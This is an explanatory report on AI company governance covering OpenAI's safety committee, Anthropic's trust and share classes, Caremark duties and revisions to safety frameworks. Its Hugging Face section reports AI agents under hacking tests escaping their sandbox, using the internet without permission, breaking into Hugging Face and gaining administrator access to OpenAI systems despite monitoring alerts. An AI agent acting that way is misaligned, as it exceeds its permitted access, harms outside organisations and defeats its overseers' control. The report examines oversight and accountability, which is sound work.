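The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said under oath that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of models, and that on other occasions its requests for more data before a final review had also held up a release. He reported no pushback from the company. A committee that existed only for show would be unlikely to delay products. But the passages of his testimony that Not For Private Gain cites don't name the models or say how long the delays lasted. The committee is also older than the agreement,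 so some of the delays may have happened before it.

Lévesque (2026), a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, is more pessimistic. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, she argues that the leading AI companies all end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest", whatever their legal structure. Kolter's testimony is evidence against such a broad claim, but it is weak evidence while nobody outside OpenAI knows what the delays cost.

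For most of the year, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. In July 2026, OpenAI appointed two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC. He will attend PBC board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

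Christiano is unusually critical of the AI industry for someone a company would choose. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports that he has said the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The Foundation credited the attorneys general with helping to strengthen its governance, and Taylor said that Christiano's experience would strengthen the board's oversight. Some people in AI safety were unhappy about the field's ties to OpenAI. In a reply to Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, another safety researcher wrote that these ties had led people in the field, including the writer, to behave with less integrity.

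The appointment satisfied the agreement. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published on the agreement's first anniversary, called the appointment the "bare minimum" and reported that it left nine of the Foundation's 11 directors on both boards. Those nine can outvote the other two on any question, including whether to remove a PBC director, who would usually be one of the nine. Christiano's seat on the SSC probably matters more, because the committee is much smaller and he can judge the technical evidence himself.

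The campaigners also question whether the PBC's directors are independent. Vélez and Vince run companies that are OpenAI customers. The *OpenAI Report Card* alleges that director Adam D'Angelo holds shares in Cerebras, which won a $20 billion contract from OpenAI about two months after the agreement. These ties don't prove that any director has put a private interest first, but the agreement lets the PBC's board, including these directors, decide which relationships compromise a director's judgment.

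The Foundation has put more of its resources into grants than into oversight. In March, Taylor (2026) announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. He also named several senior hires and said the board was looking for an executive director. Part of the money will support independent testing of AI models, which could help the public judge OpenAI. However, Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help the SSC, whose members serve part-time. At the trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

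A lack of staff would not necessarily breach the agreement. The campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card* reads the agreement as requiring the Foundation to staff the SSC properly, but the PBC only has to provide what the Foundation reasonably requires. If the Foundation's directors, nine of whom also sit on the PBC's board, never ask for staff, the PBC has no request to fulfil.

The public would have learned more from the annual report than from any other commitment. Not For Private Gain had found no such report by September 2026 and listed eight subjects the first one should cover, including how OpenAI defines a safety decision, when the SSC has used its powers, and whether it would keep those powers if OpenAI sold shares to the public. OpenAI appears not to have published a report by early December, more than 13 months after the reorganisation. The agreement sets no date for the first report,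 so OpenAI could argue that "at least annually" gives it until the end of the year. That would be a weak argument, because the report is one of the few commitments that anyone can check without inside information.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They copied private code and gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The incident was the first serious test of the restructuring agreements, because OpenAI's staff made a series of safety decisions while the problem grew.

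The first warning signs came in late May, when an internal team noticed agents communicating and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. On-call staff traced it to agents in the evaluation and decided they did not need to stop it, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported from the company's technical report. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, repaired the service and restarted the evaluations. By 8 July the agents had found another way out, and within days they had breached Hugging Face.

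OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes some of this to poor communication, because the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the other team had seen in May. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised a new alert on 19 July, staff connected it with Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI made its role public the next day. In its first statement, OpenAI credited its security team with finding the activity "internally". That is true of the activity on OpenAI's own systems, but Hugging Face had already published its own account. OpenAI has since conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond earlier.

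OpenAI has not disclosed what the SSC knew before 21 July, including whether anyone told it about the signs in May, the alert in June or the decision to restart the tests in July. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident and receiving regular briefings on new controls, which the company had adopted "at the cost of research velocity".

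The SSC's best-known power, to halt releases, would not have helped, because the model chiefly responsible for the incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The committee's broader authority over "model development" did cover the tests, and it could have demanded stricter isolation or monitoring. But a part-time committee can use that authority only if someone promptly tells it what is happening inside the laboratory, and the agreement guarantees its chair only the information that the PBC's directors receive.

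Not For Private Gain cites the incident as a reason to doubt that OpenAI follows the rule that safety decisions consider only the mission. The incident is weak support for that doubt, because the rule binds directors and the known decisions came from staff. OpenAI also had a reason unrelated to profit for testing with reduced safeguards, which was to measure the most its models could do. The company may well have continued the tests because it was in a hurry to develop new models, but proving that would take internal records that probably only an investigator with legal powers could get.

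### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

Several attorneys general sought such records. Alabama, which has no agreement with OpenAI, moved first. In late August its attorney general, Steve Marshall, opened an investigation under consumer-protection law (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, at the end of that month (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subject as incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models. Baker reported on 2 November that Delaware had served its own subpoena (*Delaware DOJ launches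 probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Jennings does not appear to have announced an outcome.

In November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. He also alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. In its August account, however, OpenAI said it made the connection itself and then notified Hugging Face.

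No court has ruled on these allegations. According to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, OpenAI responds that it has published technical reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) emphasises the accusations that OpenAI made deceptive claims about safety and developed models that could put the public at risk.

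California brought the case under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so Bonta could have sued over the incident even without the 2025 agreement. These laws also let him seek civil penalties, which the agreement does not provide for. But any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of charitable assets, which Bonta is also responsible for protecting.

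## Boards and trustees who can override investors

California sued OpenAI about four months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. People inside a company can act sooner than the state because they can stop a decision before anyone carries it out. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given directors or trustees the power to override investors to protect the company's stated purpose. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) call such people mission guardians and "agents without principals", since they answer only to themselves. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit were such guardians in November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back within days.

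### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit had complete legal control of the for-profit subsidiary at the time. Its six directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. The directors chose their own successors, and neither Microsoft nor any other investor could appoint or remove one. OpenAI had warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Any four directors could dismiss the chief executive without consulting anyone.

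On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. They also removed Brockman as chair of the board, and he resigned from the company that day. In a public statement they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples, so employees had little reason to take their side. Investors spent the weekend pressing for his return, and by Monday Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them, as Fried and Reiter recount. Sutskever also signed it. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, following what Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, calls an "unprecedented employee revolt". Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

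No court overturned the dismissal, and the directors' legal right to make it was never seriously in doubt. They controlled OpenAI's name, models and contracts, but they could not make anyone work there. California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, so the staff could have resumed much of their work there. Leaving with hundreds of colleagues for a promised job was far less risky than leaving alone. Many employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, which buyers would not have paid if the staff had left.

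The directors could have let the staff leave. According to The New York Times, Toner told OpenAI's executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. The wording supports her, since the mission concerns humanity and does not mention OpenAI's survival. But the employees would have gone on building similar systems at Microsoft, where shareholders elect the directors. OpenAI's board would probably have lost control of the technology without slowing capability progress much.

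People still disagree about why the directors acted. An independent review found a breakdown in trust, as Stokel-Walker notes. In its March 2024 summary of that review, OpenAI added that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Fried and Reiter say safety was apparently part of the reason. These accounts overlap, because part-time directors cannot judge whether a company is safe if they don't believe what its chief executive tells them.

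### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI before the crisis, gave the job of protecting the company's purpose to a body outside its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trust has seats for five trustees, none of whom may have a financial interest in Anthropic. It began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in the company's first investment documents in 2021 and took its present form in 2023. It is legally a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries, and its aim is the same as the company's.

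The trustees hold special shares, called Class T, that let them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Under the company's listing documents, they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. In 2023 they could elect one of five directors, and that number was to rise as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. Since February 2026 they have had the right to elect four of seven, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. One of those four seats requires additional approval, so the trustees may not be entirely free to choose their majority.

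A trustee who objects to the launch of a model must therefore persuade the directors or replace them. To do either in time, the trustees need to know what is happening. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's analysis of the company's charter, Anthropic must warn them before it takes certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trustees can also request information and resources, but Anthropic may refuse, for example to protect customers' confidential information or where the cost would clearly exceed the benefit to the trust.

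The trustees' right to elect a majority of the board gives them less control if they leave a seat empty. Jay Kreps, who appears to have held one of their seats, resigned as a director in May 2026, and they had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have cast the deciding vote whenever the two groups disagreed.

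Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now choose one another by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Before choosing a trustee, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and notify the board's nominating committee. One member of that committee is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a founder, who is Dario Amodei's sister. Nasdaq normally requires an independent committee, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) explains that Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. The trust's power therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee.

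Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains from the original five trustees. Paul Christiano, another of the five, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the other current trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says this looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). People this well established don't need Anthropic's favour, which should help them to be independent. But they would depend on specialists to judge whether a worrying test result justified delaying a model, and many of the best-informed specialists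 work for Anthropic.

John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust for Anthropic, described three ways to change it in their 2023 account on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Trustees and stockholders can agree to a change. Trustees and directors could also agree to one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board, so that route has presumably closed. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this provision a "failsafe" and said the required supermajority would grow with the trust's power.

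Outsiders have had trouble finding out how the failsafe works. loops found no provision in the charter that let stockholders override the trust, and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Days before Anthropic filed its listing documents, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

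### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic filed its listing documents on 26 October 2026 and completed the share sale on 20 November. It now has five classes of stock.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, employees | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
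| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

The founders' Class F share is the most important addition. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, or roughly a tenth of the company for all seven combined. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the Class F share would keep its 50.1% after they did, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the share,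 its votes follow the split among Class A holders.

Stockholders fill the three board seats that the trust does not, in a general vote. Before the listing, holders of common stock filled two of them and investors with preferred stock filled the third. Anthropic created the investors' seat in 2023 so that their views would be "directly represented on the board into the future", but the seat lasted only about three years. The founders can now fill all three seats, and Anthropic warns buyers of its Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

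The founders cannot use their 50.1% to choose the trust's directors. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing, however, that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, but not alone. The employees would do this through Class E, which Anthropic limits to "certain limited matters". In ordinary elections, employees have no vote on the trust's directors.

The founders' share may also have changed who controls the failsafe. If Anthropic counts failsafe votes the same way as general votes, all the other stockholders together have 49.9% and cannot form a supermajority without the founders. That would protect the trust from a campaign by Wall Street investors, but not from an alliance of founders and staff, similar to the one between the chief executive and staff that defeated OpenAI's board.

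The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the company that holds it. Vonk (2026) writes in *Anthropic goes public* that this could happen in five years or in thirty. Class A holders would then decide the general vote, and the board would split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trustees to run Anthropic from that point on.

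Voting rules do not restrain investors who have other kinds of leverage. Microsoft had such leverage over OpenAI in 2023, although it could not vote for the company's directors. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting stock. In a private sale alongside the listing, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock. Five of the seven buyers sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Anthropic has committed to paying roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts set out when Anthropic can draw on some of its financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. He has no evidence that a supplier has used these terms to influence the company.

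### The Ben & Jerry's case

Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians can do too much as well as too little, although the usual criticism is that they are too weak. Public benefit is so hard to measure that nobody can reward guardians for achieving it as investors reward managers for profit, and guardians whom nobody can dismiss have little reason to stop when they are wrong. They may then harm both investors and their own cause, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

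Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that the consumer goods group Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to an 11-member board on which nine directors elected their own successors and could be removed only by a majority of the nine. These directors had primary responsibility for the company's "social mission" and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever controlled the finances and operations and appointed the chief executive. For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. The directors say they once persuaded Unilever to drop a plan to close a factory in Vermont.

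In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in territories that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Its directors had insisted on this over the objections of the company's owner, Unilever. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor intervened, and the directors and Unilever went to court. Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). In 2022 Unilever enabled the licensee to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories, against the directors' wishes. Three years later it spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's.

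Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors endangered the investors' whole stake. Altman kept his job, most of the directors who had opposed him left, and prominent researchers such as Sutskever and Mira Murati later started competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that investors should have a "kill switch", their term for Anthropic's failsafe, because guardians who expect investors to object strongly will then compromise before a crisis. Fried told Gioino that guardians can still use their power to push a company in some direction, "but they can't go too far".

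### Can investors dismiss a guardian who still guards?

Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind, and only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had guardians whom investors could not remove. Both of those arrangements failed, but two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, particularly since one lasted two decades first. Fried and Reiter exclude the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey, which have both outside investors and a controlling foundation or trust, because the foundation's and trust's missions fit well with profit. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves a sample of only companies where a serious conflict was likely from the start. Fried has disclosed that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

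The directors' lack of power explains the Ben & Jerry's case at least as well. Their aim failed because Unilever controlled the business and could arrange the sales without them. With more power, they might have harmed investors more, but they might also have got what they wanted. They were also not fully protected from removal, since Ben & Jerry's forced out the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, in December 2025 by introducing term limits. The boycott cannot explain all of Unilever's losses, because its share price also fell in January 2022, when its £50 billion bid for a consumer health business failed.

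The claim that OpenAI's directors made the company less safe depends on what Altman and the departing researchers would have done otherwise, which nobody knows. If the directors acted mainly because they thought Altman was dishonest, the episode is also weaker evidence about guardians who pursue a mission too zealously.

A more basic problem with the kill switch is that investors have the strongest motive to use it when the public most needs the guardians to stand firm. Suppose the trust's directors want to withhold a model that would earn $50 billion, because they see a 5% chance that it will cause a catastrophe. The investors would lose the whole $50 billion, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Fried and Reiter concede that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little. They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies would benefit society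 much, because unguarded competitors would take up the opportunities that guarded companies gave up.

The trust's designers had answered part of this objection in 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman called the trust a "modest experiment" and argued that the failsafe protects stockholders while everyone learns whether the design works. Anthropic wrote that such a structure is rarely right the first time, but that the trust also had to withstand attempts to get around it "while the stakes are high". The required supermajority therefore rises, making the trust harder to undo as the technology becomes more dangerous. Anthropic also expected the trustees to leave everyday business alone and focus on extreme events, so investors should seldom have reason to remove them.

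These replies address the risk of a badly designed trust better than the risk from investors who fully understand the design and want their $50 billion. But a large supermajority is hard to assemble and takes time, while the directors can delay a launch immediately. A guardian whom investors can eventually dismiss may therefore be able to delay a launch by weeks or months, which could be enough to finish a safety test but not to keep a product off the market permanently. Fried acknowledges that Anthropic's switch is untested. Sutskever and Murati, who both saw OpenAI's crisis from inside, gave their own companies no guardians.

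### The duty to monitor

Guardians are optional, but the directors of every Delaware corporation, including a PBC, have a duty to oversee it. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a health care company that paid about $250 million over improper payments to doctors. In the 1996 case about the company's directors, Chancellor William Allen wrote that a board must try in good faith to set up a system that brings problems to its attention. Under later decisions, directors breach the duty if they make no real effort to set up such a system or knowingly ignore its warnings.

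Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on, because the plaintiff must prove bad faith, not just carelessness. But directors who lose such a case may have to pay damages themselves, which is unlikely in a suit over a PBC's duty to balance.

Plaintiffs have had more success since 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination in the company's plants, but the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report such problems. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food safety regulations and that inspectors had visited its plants. The court let the lawsuit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only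 ice cream, and the directors had to make their own effort to monitor it. Two years later, a Delaware judge allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over the crashes of two 737 MAX aircraft, and the case settled for $237.5 million.

A court could easily decide that model safety is mission critical for an AI developer. The board would then need to discuss safety regularly, require managers to report dangerous test results and serious incidents, and keep minutes showing that it did so. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee. These committees would make it hard for a plaintiff to claim that either board had made no effort.

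After an event like the Hugging Face incident, a plaintiff would more likely argue that directors ignored warnings. But if the warnings never reached the board, its reporting system worked badly, which is not the same as directors acting in bad faith.

Like the duty to balance, the duty to monitor leaves directors free to approve a risky launch after careful discussion. Delaware judges are much more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring breaches of the law than for taking commercial risks, and they refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for its losses on subprime mortgages. The duty will therefore cover more of AI safety as legislators write more safety requirements into law. Any damages go to the company and depend on its own losses, so a disaster that mostly hurt outsiders might produce a small award.

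Even so, ordinary stockholders who cannot elect Anthropic's directors could still sue them under this duty. The 2% or $2 million threshold for PBC lawsuits applies to claims about balancing, so it should not block a Caremark claim. Someone who owned a single Class A share when the directors failed to act could bring one, and could first ask to inspect the board's minutes, as the plaintiff in *Marchand* did.

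### DeepMind and Google

A developer that belongs to a larger group has no outside stockholders, and the parent can remove its directors at any time. DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, has been in this position since Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Its founders, among them Demis Hassabis, got Google to agree to an ethics board as part of the deal. Google never publicly named the board's members.

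The founders then spent years trying to recover some independence, The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021. They argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. One plan would have turned DeepMind into a company without shareholders, a form that British nonprofits often use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, would have kept funding the research and received an exclusive licence to the results, provided it did not use them for weapons or surveillance.

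Google ended the talks in 2021. Hassabis told the staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Google had little reason to agree to more, because it already owned the laboratory, which had lost £477 million in 2019 and could not have paid for its research alone. The founders' best opportunity had come before the sale, when they could still refuse to sell. Before its own sale to Unilever, Ben & Jerry's had its directors' powers written into the merger agreement and related contracts, so those directors could later take Unilever to court. DeepMind's founders had no comparable enforceable right to independence.

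In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both. Two years later Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and Hassabis co-wrote the blog post that introduced the new principles.

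## Safety frameworks and whether companies keep them

Google withdrew its pledge on weapons by publishing new principles, and a developer can replace its safety framework the same way. But a framework is far more specific than a pledge, so outsiders have much more to check. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

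### How a purpose becomes a rule

A framework starts with a threat, such as someone using a model to make a biological weapon. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the threat becomes serious. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, a model crosses one such threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

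Staff test new models for that ability, and if a model has it, the developer must have certain safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards for this threshold include protections against theft of the model's weights, as well as classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the tests and safeguards are good enough. They also propose changes to the policy. The board approves these changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees cannot veto them. However, both the board and the trustees must approve the risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger from competitors' models. A company in a race will often be tempted to argue this way, so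 the trustees' veto over the report could matter a great deal, but Anthropic has not specified who judges how large a part the argument played.

### One threshold, from wording to consequences

AI that speeds up AI research could bring every other dangerous capability sooner, perhaps before anyone has prepared for it. Anthropic added a threshold for this threat in October 2024. It now considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research.

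"Dramatic" means double the normal rate, so that one year brings as much progress as two years otherwise would. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient:

Normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times

Year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81 times

Anthropic defines the normal rate as the higher of the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

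In July 2026 Anthropic ruled out a broader reading of the threshold. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools only restored that pace, AI would have doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic would not count the threshold as met in this case, because progress might be no faster than before. The company wrote that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, and that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

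No single test can show whether a company has crossed such a threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than twofold. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, called it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amendment to its stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers both expected and observed acceleration.

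Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. The third version contained the determination, and Zinner found no separate announcement of it. Securities law penalises companies that hide important facts from buyers of their shares, so the listing probably made Anthropic disclose the determination sooner than its own policy required. Under that policy, its next full risk report could have waited until February.

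Meeting the threshold obliged Anthropic to do surprisingly little. Its plan for this point has five parts:

- research projects on ambitious new kinds of security
- logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems search for signs of misconduct by people or models
- systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended
- internal attempts to defeat its safeguards that work better than those of the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses
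- published risk reports that at least one independent expert reviews

Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic (2026)). In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reports that in October, almost three months early, it met its goal for internal attacks on its safeguards. That goal covered only safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, although the plan was worded more broadly. Anthropic also calls its roadmap goals "not hard commitments", although it promises to grade its progress in public.

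Anthropic lists much more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Under these recommendations, a developer at this threshold should be able to show that even well-resourced states are unlikely to steal its models, and that no employee, including the chief executive, could use them to cause a catastrophe. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, dramatic acceleration would have required security against theft by states. The company had promised not to train or deploy models without the required safeguards, so the same declaration a year earlier could have stopped its work.

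The current policy still requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead, meaning that no competitor has or will soon have a comparably capable model. The second is when every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong case that its models are safe, and Anthropic cannot yet match their protections. Neither situation seems to have applied in November. Dario Amodei wrote that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", and few people would say that all of them have made a strong case for safety.

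The outside review requirement also has a gap. Anthropic must obtain a full review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses this threshold. But the November determination was about the expected pace of progress and did not name a model, so Anthropic could argue that it has no such model yet.

Twenty days after the filing, Amodei announced steps that the policy did not require. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier,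 Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the waiting period hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of recursive self-improvement and extremely powerful AI. Six waiting periods would add at most 84 days, and probably fewer, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. The six-week training delay is more substantial and is better evidence that Anthropic will give something up for safety, but no rule required the delay. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current on 2 December.

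### What the companies changed

All three companies have revised their frameworks, usually adding some protections while removing others.

| Framework | Added or tightened | Loosened or made conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Threshold for AI that advances AI research | Full tests every six months instead of every three |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold for helping state weapons programmes | No longer promises to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
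| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | None | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports and a public roadmap | Strictest safeguards become recommendations for the industry |
| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Trustees can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | At least 200 employees see the full risk reports, instead of all regular staff |
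| OpenAI, April 2025 | Separate category for AI that improves itself | Drops persuasion as a tracked danger; may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended security levels; approach to deceptive models | Adoption may depend on whether other developers do the same |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Threshold for harmful manipulation; safety reviews for some internal uses | None of comparable size |

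The largest change was Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. An earlier version let the company deploy a model only if it was well short of the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic now argues that this restriction could backfire, because if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

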